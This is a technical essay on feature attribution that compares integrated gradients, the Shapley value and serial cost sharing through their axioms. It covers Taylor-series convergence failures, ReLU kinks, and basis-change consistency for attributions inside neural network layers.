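Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, gives an example from credit scoring. The model counts an applicant's overdue debts, where x₁ is the number overdue by more than two months and x₂ the number overdue by one to two months. A longer delay is always more serious, so an extra debt in x₁ should always raise the predicted risk of default by at least as much as an extra debt in x₂. Chen argues that the attribution per debt should also be at least as large for x₁ as for x₂. This requirement is symmetric monotonicity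 applied to two features of one model. IG always satisfies it, but the Shapley value does not.

In one of Chen's examples, the risk is min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3), where x₁ is the number of longer debts and x₂ is the number of shorter ones. Suppose an applicant has six longer debts and one shorter one, and the baseline is no debts. IG gives 0.046 to each longer debt and 0.023 to the shorter one. The Shapley value gives 0.25 to x₁ and 0.05 to x₂, so each longer debt gets 0.042 and the shorter one gets 0.05. The Shapley value reverses the order because it adds all six longer debts at once, and most of them have no effect once the risk reaches its limit. If the seven debts were separate features, the Shapley value would give 0.045 to each longer debt and 0.029 to the shorter one.

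Not every ranking of features is this strong. In Chen's example of admission to a science programme, a point in mathematics is worth more than a verbal point when the two scores are equal, but an applicant with strong mathematics and very weak verbal skills may gain more from a verbal point. If an applicant's two scores are equal and the baseline is zero, both IG and the Shapley value give mathematics at least as much credit. (Chen also discusses demand monotonicity, a different condition about what happens when a feature's own value rises.)

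### Degrees and dollars

Unlike debts, most features don't share a unit. Suppose predicted electricity demand rises by 3 for each degree Celsius and by 2 for each thousand dollars of household income. Temperature has the larger slope, but if we record it in Fahrenheit, its slope is 5/3 and income's is larger. It seems strange for an axiom about explanations to depend on a comparison that changes with the choice of units.

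The reply is that IG satisfies the axiom in any units. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies both the slope and the credit per degree by 5/9, so the order of the credits reverses along with the order of the slopes. Linearity strengthens the reply. If temperature's slope is everywhere k times income's, symmetric monotonicity and linearity together require the credit per degree to be k times the credit per thousand dollars. A change of units only changes k, so anyone who accepts both axioms in one set of units has accepted symmetric monotonicity in all of them.

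Like ASI, this reply applies only to conversions that keep equal steps equal, which excludes changes such as recording x₁² instead of x₁. The axiom measures credit per unit of change, so it assumes that a unit means the same everywhere on the scale.

It is harder to decide where a method should evaluate the slopes. The slope of x₂³/3 in x₂ and the slope of x₁x₂² in x₁ are both x₂². In the first case, x₂ is the feature that moves, so it has to pass through every value between 0 and 1. In the second, x₂ could stay at 0 or at 1 while x₁ moves. Symmetric monotonicity requires the same average of x₂² in both cases. This is reasonable if x₂ is a temperature, because the values in between can occur just as the endpoints can. It is much less reasonable if x₂ records whether an applicant has a guarantor, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For every actual applicant, x₁x₂² equals x₁x₂, but the axioms give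 x₁ a credit of 1/3 for x₁x₂² and 1/2 for x₁x₂.

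## Attribution to monomials, and the functions the theorems cover

A fourth way to single out IG starts from monomials, which are products of powers such as x₁²x₂. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove that IG is the only linear attribution method that divides every monomial among its variables in proportion to their exponents and also satisfies a continuity condition. As worded, the condition fails for many of the functions they wanted to cover, including networks with sigmoid units, but it can be fixed. ReLU networks raise a separate problem for all the theorems, because IG can be undefined at their kinks.

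### Two ways to divide a product

With a zero baseline, the monomial rule divides x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ by giving x₁ the share a/(a + b) and x₂ the share b/(a + b). With more features, each share is the feature's exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. (For other baselines, the rule applies to powers of xᵢ − x′ᵢ.) IG follows this rule because every feature grows in proportion to t on the straight line. The credit to x₁ is

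x₁ · ∫₀¹ a(tx₁)ᵃ⁻¹(tx₂)ᵇ dt = a/(a + b) · x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, which rises from 0 at the baseline (0,0) to 2¹⁰¹ at the input (2,2). IG attributes 100/101 of the increase to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, while the Shapley value attributes half to each, a split they call "unsophisticated".

One argument for their view is that the output is a product of 101 equal factors, and 100 of them come from x₁. If each factor were a separate feature, symmetry would give each one 1/101 of the credit, so the 100 factors from x₁ would get 100/101 in total. The Shapley value also gives each separate factor 1/101, but it gives those 100 factors only 1/2 in total when they are combined into a single feature. The model is also far more sensitive to x₁, since raising x₁ by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x₂ by 1% increases it by only 1%.

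The argument for the equal split is that the output is 0 if either feature is 0, so whichever feature switches last adds the whole 2¹⁰¹. Someone who wants to know what each feature's presence adds has no reason to treat them differently. Recording x₁² instead of x₁ also changes the exponents, and therefore IG's shares, but not the Shapley value's shares.

The monomial rule is also odd in that its shares do not depend on the size of the inputs. At the input (1, 1000), x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ equals 1000, and IG credits x₁ with about 990 of this, although multiplying by 1¹⁰⁰ changes nothing. But x₁ equals 1 only in one choice of units, and in another it could be 10 or 0.1. Any method that satisfies linearity and ASI must divide a given monomial in the same shares at every input with no zeros, since we can rescale each such input to (1, …, 1).

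Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare the Shapley value and IG by breaking a model into pure interactions. A pure interaction among some features depends on exactly those features and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. If the effect of a single feature also counts as a pure interaction, every model can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus a sum of pure interactions. With a zero baseline, for instance, 5 + 3x₁² + sin x₂ + x₁x₂² consists of the constant 5, an effect of x₁, an effect of x₂ and the interaction x₁x₂². The Shapley value divides each pure interaction equally among its features, as John Harsanyi noticed in 1963, and it is the only linear method that does so. IG divides an interaction according to the monomials it contains.

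### From monomials to other functions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the rule beyond monomials using linearity and Taylor polynomials. Let Tₗ be the Taylor polynomial of F at the baseline, with all terms up to total degree *l*. Their continuity condition requires the attributions for Tₗ to approach those for F as *l* grows. Linearity and the monomial rule determine the attributions for each Tₗ, and the continuity condition then determines those for F.

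For example, F = x₁eˣ² (x₁ times the exponential of x₂) has the Taylor series

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂²/2 + x₁x₂³/6 + …

From (0,0) to (1,1), the rule gives x₁ all of the first term, half of the second, a third of the third and so on. The running total for x₁ is 1, 1.5, 1.667, 1.708 and 1.717 over the first five terms, and it converges to e − 1, or about 1.718. The function increases by e in total, so x₂ gets 1. Integrating the derivatives along the straight line gives the same attributions, while the Shapley value gives 1.859 to x₁ and 0.859 to x₂.

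Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) omit linearity when they restate the theorem, although they include it in their summary of the results. The theorem needs linearity because, without it, a method could use IG for single monomials and their multiples, and the Shapley value for everything else. This method would follow the monomial rule. It would also satisfy the continuity condition wherever the Taylor series converges, because the Taylor polynomials of a function with several terms soon have several terms themselves.

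### An axiom or the formula restated?

The monomial rule looks more like the IG formula restated for simple functions than like an axiom. It states IG's answer for monomials, and every polynomial is a sum of monomials, so little is left to prove. Proportionality gives the answer only for functions of the sum of the inputs, so a function like x₁²x₂ needs further proof, and symmetric monotonicity only compares attributions without giving their values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn present the result mainly as a reduction. Anyone who accepts linearity and continuity only has to decide how to divide a monomial's value among the inputs.

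That decision needs an argument, because other rules look reasonable too. Suppose we divide monomials in proportion to the squares of the exponents, so that x₁²x₂ is split 4 : 1 instead of 2 : 1. Extended by linearity and Taylor series, this rule gives a method that satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and ASI wherever the series converges absolutely. Nothing about its treatment of single monomials seems clearly wrong. But consider

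x₁(1 − x₂)⁴ = x₁ − 4x₁x₂ + 6x₁x₂² − 4x₁x₂³ + x₁x₂⁴

from (0,0) to (1,1). Under the squares rule, the shares of x₁ in the five terms are 1, 1/2, 1/5, 1/10 and 1/17, so its credit is 1 − 2 + 6/5 − 2/5 + 1/17, or about −0.14. Yet the function never falls when x₁ rises. With IG, the shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the credit is 1/5.

The squares rule therefore violates NDP, the requirement that non-decreasing functions get non-negative attributions, but we see this only when we add monomials together. A good justification of the exponent rule has to come from principles like NDP. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give one in their proof of the symmetric monotonicity theorem, where they derive the monomial rule as a lemma. The argument about 101 factors is another, for readers who accept symmetry and agree that a feature made by merging equal factors should get the sum of their credits. Without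 such a justification, the theorem based on the exponent rule describes IG accurately but gives no independent reason to use it.

### Taylor series that diverge

An analytic function equals its Taylor series near each point, but the series may stop converging a short distance away. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn overlook this in both papers. They define their class as all functions analytic on the box of possible inputs. They state that, for every such function, the Taylor polynomials at the baseline converge uniformly to the function on the whole box, and that all their derivatives converge uniformly to the function's corresponding derivatives.

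The one-feature function F(x) = 1/(1 + x²) is a counterexample. With baseline 0, its Taylor series is 1 − x² + x⁴ − x⁶ + …, which converges only when x is between −1 and 1. At x = 2, the first five Taylor polynomials equal 1, −3, 13, −51 and 205. IG attributes to x each polynomial's change from its baseline value of 1, so the attributions are 0, −4, 12, −52 and 204. These diverge, while the attribution for F is 1/5 − 1 = −4/5, so IG fails the continuity condition. Every other linear method that follows the monomial rule must give these polynomials the same attributions and fails too, so no method satisfies the theorem's conditions as literally stated.

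The function is smooth between 0 and 2, but over the complex numbers 1/(1 + z²) becomes infinite at z = i and z = −i, both at distance 1 from zero. A Taylor series converges only up to the distance of the nearest such singularity, so the series around zero does not converge beyond 1.

The same thing happens with standard components of neural networks. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is singular where e⁻ᶻ = −1, and the points nearest to zero where this happens are πi and −πi. Its Taylor series at 0 therefore converges only for z between about −3.14 and 3.14. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), which is a smooth version of ReLU, has the same limit. At z = 4, the sigmoid is 0.98, but adding its Taylor terms one at a time, starting from 1/2, gives 1.5, 0.17, 2.3, −1.15 and 4.44. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn name sigmoid networks as members of their class, yet a single sigmoid unit whose weighted sum goes from 0 at the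 baseline to 4 at the input breaks the condition. (If the weighted sum is b at the baseline, it can change by up to √(b² + π²) before the series diverges.)

The theorems based on proportionality and symmetric monotonicity don't have this problem. Their proofs also approximate functions by polynomials, but use polynomials that fit the derivatives across the whole box instead of Taylor polynomials, which fit best at the baseline.

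### Repairing the continuity condition

The simplest repair is to keep only the functions whose Taylor series at the given baseline converges absolutely on some box around the baseline with the given input inside it. The derivatives of the series then converge uniformly between baseline and input, as the proof requires. This class contains all polynomials, exponentials and sines, and any function built from them by adding, multiplying and composing. It leaves out many sigmoid networks, which were a major reason for considering analytic functions.

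A better repair is to require that the attributions for a sequence of polynomials converge to those for F whenever the polynomials and their first partial derivatives converge uniformly to F and its first partial derivatives on the box between baseline and input. IG satisfies this condition because it only integrates partial derivatives along a line in the box. Such polynomials exist for every function with continuous partial derivatives, so the theorem now covers all analytic functions and many others.

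For 1/(1 + x²) on the interval from 0 to 2, we can get such polynomials from the Taylor series at x = 1 instead of at the baseline. The distance from 1 to i is √2, so this series and its derivative converge on the whole interval. A polynomial in x − 1 is also a polynomial in x, so the monomial rule and linearity still determine its attributions, which now approach −4/5.

NDP could also replace the continuity condition. The monomial rule gives linear functions their usual attributions, so NDP ensures that functions with nearly equal partial derivatives get nearly equal attributions, as in the proof about proportionality. An advantage of this version is that NDP means something to people who read explanations, whereas the continuity condition is mainly a technical requirement.

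### Extending the theorems to ReLU networks

ReLU networks are not analytic, because ReLU has a kink at zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend their other characterizations to feed-forward networks that combine analytic layers with ReLU. These networks can include max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such a network is analytic everywhere in the box between baseline and input except on a set of measure zero, which contains the kinks. For a fixed baseline, IG therefore exists for almost every input. But the line from baseline to input also has measure zero, so it can run entirely along a kink, as the line from (0,0) to (1,1) does for max(x₁, x₂). Such ties are more common in practice than the measure-zero result suggests. In a uniform patch of an image, the same filter gives equal values at neighbouring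 positions. With a black baseline, these values stay equal along the whole line, so a max-pooling layer can stay tied all the way. Software resolves such ties by some convention and still returns numbers, but the theorems don't cover those numbers.

Where IG exists, the proofs squeeze the network's attributions between those for analytic functions. Suppose feature i increases from baseline to input, and a method agrees with IG on analytic functions and satisfies NDP.

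1. The slope of the network F in feature i exists away from the kinks, and it never exceeds some number L in size, because the network is Lipschitz. At the kinks, we assign the slope the value −L.

2. With these values filled in, the slope is the limit of an increasing sequence of continuous functions that lie below it. We can replace each of them by a polynomial that is still below the slope.

3. Integrating these polynomials with respect to xᵢ gives analytic functions F₁, F₂ and so on. The differences F − F₁, F − F₂, … never decrease as xᵢ increases, so by NDP the credit to feature i for F is at least its credit for each of these functions, which is the IG credit.

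4. If the kinks occupy zero length on the straight line, the IG credits for F₁, F₂, … approach the IG credit for F. The method must therefore give feature i at least this much. Approximating the slope from above shows that it can't give more.

For example, let F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the path running from (0,0) to (1,1). The slope in x₁ jumps from 0 to 1 where the sum of the features passes 1, and IG gives x₁ a credit of 1/2. A slope that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 1 to 1 + δ stays below the original slope and gives a credit of 1/2 − δ/4. One that rises as the sum goes from 1 − δ to 1 stays above it and gives 1/2 + δ/4. Both credits approach 1/2 as δ shrinks to 0, so 1/2 is the only possible credit for x₁.

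On max(x₁, x₂), the same argument gives almost no information. The slope in x₁ is 0 on one side of the diagonal and 1 on the other. On the diagonal, a continuous function that stays below the slope is therefore at most 0, and one that stays above it is at least 1. The argument thus allows any credit for x₁ between 0 and 1.

How this argument applies depends on the theorem. For averages of monotone path methods, almost every path in the average must spend no time on the kinks, and the average that gives the attributions for analytic functions then also gives them for the network. The theorem about proportionality already includes NDP among its axioms. Symmetric monotonicity compares partial derivatives, which a ReLU network may lack at some points, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer two versions of that theorem. One adds NDP to the axioms, and the other restates symmetric monotonicity without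 derivatives. The restated axiom compares [F(x + zeᵢ) − F(x)]/z with [G(x + zeⱼ) − G(x)]/z for all sufficiently small steps z, where eᵢ and eⱼ are unit steps in features i and j. Applied to a non-decreasing network and the zero function, it implies NDP. The theorem about single monotone paths doesn't need this argument, because its proof already uses test models built from ReLUs.

### The softplus limit

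The monomial theorem covers only analytic functions, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn connect it to ReLU networks through softplus. They replace every ReLU in a network F with

s(z) = ln(1 + e^(αz))/α,

which exceeds ReLU(z) by at most ln 2/α. As α grows, the resulting analytic network Fα converges uniformly to F, and its gradient converges to that of F at almost every point. If the exceptional points occupy zero length on the straight line, the IG attributions for Fα converge to those for F.

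This result concerns IG alone. Turning it into a uniqueness theorem for ReLU networks would require assuming that every method's attributions converge in the same way. It also depends on repairing the continuity condition, because the singularities of s(z) nearest to zero are at distance π/α. With α = 10, the Taylor series at zero diverges for |z| above about 0.31, and a larger α, which approximates ReLU more closely, makes the range of convergence smaller.

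One could use the softplus limit to define IG where ties make it undefined. If we write max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and replace the ReLU with softplus, both partial derivatives equal 1/2 on the diagonal for every α. The attributions at (1,1) are then (1/2, 1/2), as symmetry would suggest.

But the limit depends on how the network computes max(x₁, x₂). Applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, so ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ is also max(x₁, x₂). If softplus replaces both ReLUs, the slope in x₁ on the diagonal is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, again for every α, and the attributions become (1/3, 2/3). The softplus limit therefore violates implementation invariance at ties. This can't happen away from ties, because there the limit is IG, which depends only on the function.

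### Kinks along the whole line

IG can also change abruptly when the input crosses a point where two arguments of a max are tied. Lundstrom and colleagues consider max(x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂), the distance between two features, with baseline (0,0). If x₁ = 1 and x₂ is slightly more than 1, the credit to x₁ is −1. If x₂ is slightly less than 1, the credit is 1, although the output is close to 0 in both cases. They prove that IG can't jump like this when the gradient changes at a limited rate.

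Economists met the same difficulty earlier, because the minimum cost of producing several goods is often a function with kinks. Haimanko proved in 2001 that the cost-sharing axioms for the Aumann-Shapley method still single out one method for non-decreasing, continuous, piecewise linear costs, even if a kink runs along the whole line. A second version of the result covers certain convex costs. Samet and colleagues had already proved uniqueness for costs whose kinks meet the line at only finitely many points. For those costs, the unique method is Aumann-Shapley.

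Haimanko calls the extended method the Mertens mechanism, after the game theorist Jean-François Mertens. At each point on the line, the method takes a tiny step in a random direction and uses the slopes of the linear piece where it lands. Each feature's credit per unit is the average of its slopes over all directions and all points on the line. Where there is no kink, every direction gives the ordinary derivative. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1,1), half the directions lead to the side where x₁ is larger, so each feature gets 1/2. For the distance between two equal features, the slopes on the two sides cancel and both features get 0.

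The random steps must come from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does. The axiom of consistency, which concerns merging goods (here, features), requires this. Suppose the model is max(x₁, x₂, (x₃ + x₄)/2) at (1,1,1,1). If we replace the average of x₃ and x₄ with a single feature, the model is symmetric in three features and each gets 1/3, so x₃ and x₄ should get 1/6 each. The average of their two random steps must therefore exceed both of the other steps a third of the time. It does with Cauchy steps, because the average of two independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them. The average of two independent normal variables varies less than one of them, so it would be the largest less than a third of the time.

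A network whose only nonlinear layers are ReLU or max-pooling is piecewise linear. Its output can decrease as an input increases, unlike the costs in the theorem, but Haimanko's proof uses additivity to extend the method to all piecewise linear functions that are zero at zero. With a zero baseline and positive inputs, these axioms therefore determine the network's attributions, even at ties. These attributions do not depend on how the network is written, unlike those from the softplus limit.

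## Consistency under a change of basis

The axioms so far take the features as given, but the coordinates that describe a layer inside a network are often arbitrary. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore proposed an axiom about changes of coordinates and argued that only IG satisfies it together with the shared axioms. Their argument omits NDP and a rule that links attributions in different coordinates, but its conclusion holds once we add both.

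### Why the coordinates can be arbitrary

Suppose a layer passes a vector of activations f to the next layer, which starts by multiplying f by a weight matrix W. If we replace f by Rf for some invertible matrix R, and W by WR⁻¹, the activations change but the product is still Wf. Bushnaq and others at Apollo Research argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that this kind of freedom hides a network's computation, and that a good description of the network should not depend on it.

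We have less freedom to change the basis right after a ReLU, because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. In general, we can then only multiply a neuron's output by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such coordinates a privileged basis. The outputs that a transformer's layers add to their running sum have no privileged basis.

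To find out how strongly each component of one layer affects each component of the next, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, use IG between layers. If Fᵢ computes component i of the next layer from the current layer's activations z, component j gets the credit

Aᵢⱼ = fⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ(αf) dα.

This is the usual formula with the layer's activations as the input and a baseline of zero.

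### The axiom and its proof sketch

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post from May 2024, states the axiom using an orthonormal basis (perpendicular axes of unit length) whose first axis points along f. In this aligned basis, the first component of f equals its length and the others are zero. The axiom requires the first component to get all the credit and the others none, on the grounds that inactive components can't influence anything.

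IG satisfies the axiom. Let g be the average gradient of F along the straight line from zero to f. IG assigns the component along a unit vector w the credit (w·g)(w·f), which is zero whenever w is perpendicular to f. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) proves that the gradient changes by the same matrix as the coordinates, so the same g works for every orthonormal basis.

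To show that no other method satisfies all five axioms, the post first cites Friedman's theorem to conclude that the method must be a weighted average of monotone path methods. It then applies the method to a test function. Let u be the component along f and v₂, …, vₙ the perpendicular components. Up to a constant, the function is

H = u · exp(−k(v₂² + … + vₙ²)), with k > 0.

It rises along the direction of f and fades away to the sides. Between zero and f, it increases by the length of f. On a path that leaves the straight line, the exponential is less than 1 for part of the way, so u gets less than the full increase. By completeness, the perpendicular components together get the rest, which is

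∫ (1 − exp(−k(v₂² + … + vₙ²))) du.

This is positive if u never decreases along the path. On a path that is monotone in the original coordinates, u never decreases, because it is the sum of the products fⱼzⱼ divided by the length of f, and each product goes from 0 to fⱼ² without decreasing. Every curved monotone path therefore gives the perpendicular components a positive total, and an average with non-negative weights can't cancel it.

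The post makes a slightly stronger claim, that no monotone path gives a negative attribution here. This is false with three or more components, where a single component's attribution can be negative, but the proof uses only the total.

### An example with rotated axes

Take the path (t, t²) from (0,0) to (1,1) and turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

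The endpoint is now (√2, 0), so v is zero at both ends. For F = uv, the credit to v is

∫ u dv = ½ ∫₀¹ (t + t²)(1 − 2t) dt = −1/6,

and u gets 1/6. On the straight line v stays at zero, and both components get nothing.

In the original coordinates, the same function is (x₁² − x₂²)/2. Each term depends on only one feature, so every path gives x₁ a credit of 1/2 and x₂ −1/2. Methods that agree in one basis can therefore disagree in another.

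The mirror-image path (t², t) gives v a credit of +1/6, so the average of the two paths passes the test on uv. The average fails on uv², where both paths give v the same negative credit. The table shows the credit to v for uv², calculated both by keeping the original paths and turning only the axes, and by reapplying the method to the model written in the new coordinates.

| Method | Original paths, new axes | Method applied afresh |
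| --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0 | 0 |
| Average of (t, t²) and (t², t), stretched | −0.024 | 0 |
| Shapley value | −0.236 | 0 |

### The missing assumptions

As in the 2017 argument, Friedman's theorem does not apply to functions that can decrease unless we add NDP. But the new axiom, read literally, then adds nothing to NDP and the shared axioms, as the last column of the table illustrates. In the aligned basis, the perpendicular components have the same value in the baseline and the input, so they stay constant on every monotone path and get zero credit. The Shapley value also satisfies the axiom if we recompute the value in each basis.

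Recomputing attributions in the new coordinates is a standard procedure. *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (2020) does this by composing the model with the map from the new coordinates back to the old ones, then applying any existing attribution method to the combined function. The proof sketch instead relies on the unstated assumption that a method uses the same paths in activation space whichever axes we choose.

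The conclusion is correct under this same-path rule, and the proof is very short if we also require NDP in every basis. The paths must then be monotone in the aligned basis. All components but the first start and end at zero, so they must stay at zero, and the path is the straight line.

The same-path rule also handles averages that include non-monotone paths. With two components u and v, suppose that v gets zero for every function.

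1. Every polynomial q(u, v) is the partial derivative in v of some function, so the average of ∫ q dv over the paths is zero.

2. Every q is also the partial derivative in u of some function. Since v gets nothing for that function, u gets its whole change, so the average of ∫ q du is the same as on the straight line.

3. The credit to any component in any other basis is a combination of such integrals, so it equals IG's.

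The paths need not be straight, since a path could include a detour and then retrace it, but the attributions equal those of IG. NDP is therefore needed only to show that the method is an average of path methods.

If the layer has at least three components, we can also link the bases without mentioning paths, by requiring that the credit to a direction not depend on which perpendicular directions complete the basis. If we assume NDP in every basis, the credits are bounded, and by completeness they have the same sum in every basis. By a theorem Andrew Gleason proved in 1957, the credit is then a quadratic function of the direction w. Directions perpendicular to f get no credit, so the credit has the form (w·g)(w·f) for some vector g. When F is a function of one weighted sum of the activations, dummy fixes the direction of g and completeness fixes its length, and the result is IG. Powers of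 such sums generate all polynomials, as in the proof from proportionality.

### Rotations compared with changes of unit

ASI covers only transformations that do not mix features. Together with symmetry, it excludes the Shapley value and the average of the two stretched curves only if we also require a single path. Requiring consistency under rotations, together with the same-path rule, excludes both methods even if we don't require a single path.

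Either requirement can be reasonable, depending on the layer. Right after a ReLU, individual neurons can be rescaled without changing the network's output if the next layer's weights compensate, which matches ASI. A transformer's residual stream has no special axes, so an attribution that depended on the choice of axes would partly reflect that choice. Apollo Research also warns that coordinate-dependent methods can take the network outside the subspace where its activations usually lie. Integrated gradients' straight-line path stays in any linear subspace that contains both the baseline and the activation vector, whereas switching one coordinate at a time can leave it.

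The axiom does not suit features such as age and income, because perpendicular directions and unit lengths are meaningful only if all features share a scale. Suppose an applicant is 20 years older than the baseline and earns 20,000 dollars more. With age in years and income in thousands of dollars, age minus income is the same for the applicant and the baseline, so it gets no credit under the axiom. If we record age in months, a different combination of the two features is perpendicular to the change. In either case, few people would ask how much credit "age minus income" deserves, so inconsistent credit for it does little harm.

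Mixtures of input features do matter for signals. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small network that distinguishes waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. IG over time points highlights moments spread periodically through the signal, which explains little. IG over frequencies attributes the output to the 1 Hz component in one class and the 4 Hz component in the other, which matches how the network works. The frequency basis is chosen for its meaning, so the argument that coordinates are arbitrary does not apply. It is still useful that IG follows the same path in both bases.

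That agreement breaks down under nonlinear changes of coordinates, which Kechris and colleagues also allow. A straight line in the new coordinates is usually curved in the old ones, so applying IG in the new coordinates changes the path. The same problem arises in hidden layers. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that attributions calculated in a learned representation can differ between networks that compute the same function through different internal representations. The Apollo axiom addresses this only when the representations differ by a rotation.

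### Baselines and data sets

The axiom assumes a baseline, and Apollo Research has no principled way of choosing one. Biases, the constants that many layers add to their weighted sums, complicate the seemingly natural choice of zero. The Local Interaction Basis treats the bias as one more component, with value 1. For the unit ReLU(2x − 1) at x = 1, a baseline of zero for both x and the bias component gives credits of 2 to x and −1 to the bias. If the bias component is also 1 in the baseline, the credits are 1 and 0.

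Using the average activation as the baseline also means that the credits may not add up to the next layer's activation measured from its own baseline. Suppose a ReLU's input is −1 or 1 equally often. The average input is 0 and the average output is 1/2, but ReLU(0) = 0. When the input is 1, the credits add up to 1, but the output is only 1/2 above its average.

The axiom has a deeper limitation when we use it to look for features. On any single data point, all the credit goes to the direction of the activation vector. In a comment below the post, one of its authors writes that every activation vector would then be its own feature, which is "clearly nonsense". A useful feature has to recur across many inputs, so we must use a data set to choose the basis.

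The paper combines each feature's credits across data points by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, because positive and negative credits could cancel in a plain average. The paper acknowledges that the result no longer satisfies completeness. For example, if the total credit is 1 on each of two data points, and one feature gets all of it on the first while another gets all of it on the second, each feature has a combined credit of about 0.71, and these add up to about 1.41.

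Bushnaq and colleagues tested the Local Interaction Basis, which they compute from activations and gradients over a data set. In small image classifiers, it isolated a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the basis gave features that were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The researchers used IG with both bases, so these experiments don't test the axiom.

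### Later use inside networks

*The Local Interaction Basis* repeats the claim that IG uniquely satisfies the five properties. Arora and colleagues are more cautious, calling IG "one solution to a set of axioms" and warning that versions for hidden layers need not satisfy them. They compare three versions:

- Conductance follows the curve that the hidden activations trace as the input moves in a straight line.
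- IG-inputs averages the gradient along that same curve, but multiplies it by the total change in the activation.
- IG-activations moves the hidden activations themselves in a straight line. If all the activations in a layer move together, this is the method that the Apollo axiom supports.

They differ on the earlier example with two hidden neurons, where h₁ rises from 0 to 1, h₂ rises to 1 and returns to 0, and the later layers compute h₁h₂.

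| Version | Credit to h₁ | Credit to h₂ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conductance | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| IG-inputs | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| IG-activations, both neurons moving together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activation vector at the end is (1,0), so the neuron axes are already the aligned basis. Conductance violates the axiom, and IG-inputs violates completeness. Yet Arora and colleagues call conductance "arguably the most principled application of IG to internals", because it changes the IG integral only by using the chain rule to pick out the part of the gradient that flows through a hidden component. Anyone who agrees has a reason to reject the axiom.

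IG-activations also had a higher average error than three other methods in the results Arora and colleagues report for Llama 3.1. The benchmark tests how well a method finds circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. The average error was 0.16 with IG-activations, 0.10 with IG-inputs, and 0.08 with a method that uses a single gradient. RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear parts with linear approximations before taking a gradient, also had an error of 0.08.

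Researchers still use IG to find circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends a version of IG, EAP-IG, as its default. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that in four larger models, EAP-IG circuits reached 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from ACDC, a different search method, reached 79–99%.

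## Axioms that single out other methods

Some axioms that sound as reasonable as those behind integrated gradients (IG) are incompatible with them. Friedman and Moulin considered four axioms alongside additivity and dummy. Two of them, scale invariance and proportionality, yield the Aumann-Shapley method. The other two, demand monotonicity and an upper bound on shares, single out serial cost sharing. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity leave only weighted averages over orders, such as the Shapley value. No other combination of the four can be satisfied together.

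### Four axioms and three methods

Each agent demands a different good. The goods are homogeneous if the cost is a function G of their total.

- Scale invariance: changing the unit of one good changes no share. This is the part of affine scale invariance (ASI) that concerns units.
- Proportionality: if the goods are homogeneous, shares are proportional to demands.
- Demand monotonicity: if one agent demands more and the others' demands stay the same, that agent's share does not fall.
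- Upper bound: if the goods are homogeneous, agent i pays at most G(n · xᵢ), which is what the total would cost if all n agents demanded as much as agent i.

The upper bound protects agents with small demands when others push the total into an expensive range. The bound cannot always be tightened to G(n · xᵢ)/n, an equal part of the cost G(n · xᵢ), even though this might seem fairer. Suppose the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a total of 1.2, and two agents demand 0.9 and 0.3. The stricter caps would be 1/2 and 0, so together they could not cover the cost of 1.

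In *Serial Cost Sharing*, Moulin and Shenker (1992) proposed the serial method for dividing the cost of a single good among n agents. The agent with the smallest demand, x₁, pays 1/n of the cost of n · x₁ units. The agent with the next smallest demand, x₂, pays the same amount plus 1/(n − 1) of the extra cost of raising the total to x₁ + (n − 1)x₂, and so on. If three agents demand 1, 2 and 3 units and s units cost s², they pay 3, 11 and 22, whereas proportional shares would be 6, 12 and 18.

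The serial method also uses a path, along which all quantities rise from zero at the same rate and each stops when it reaches its demand. The i-th coordinate at time t is therefore min(t, xᵢ). Moulin relates this path to the uniform rationing rule, which gives everyone the same amount unless they claimed less. The Shapley value corresponds to serving people in random order.

| Method | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Upper bound | Proportionality |
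| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aumann-Shapley (IG) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Serial cost sharing | no | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | no | no |

The three methods give different attributions for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), a single unit whose output is positive only when the sum of its inputs exceeds 1. At (0.9, 0.3) the output is 0.2.

| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
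| IG | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Serial cost sharing | 0.2 | 0 |

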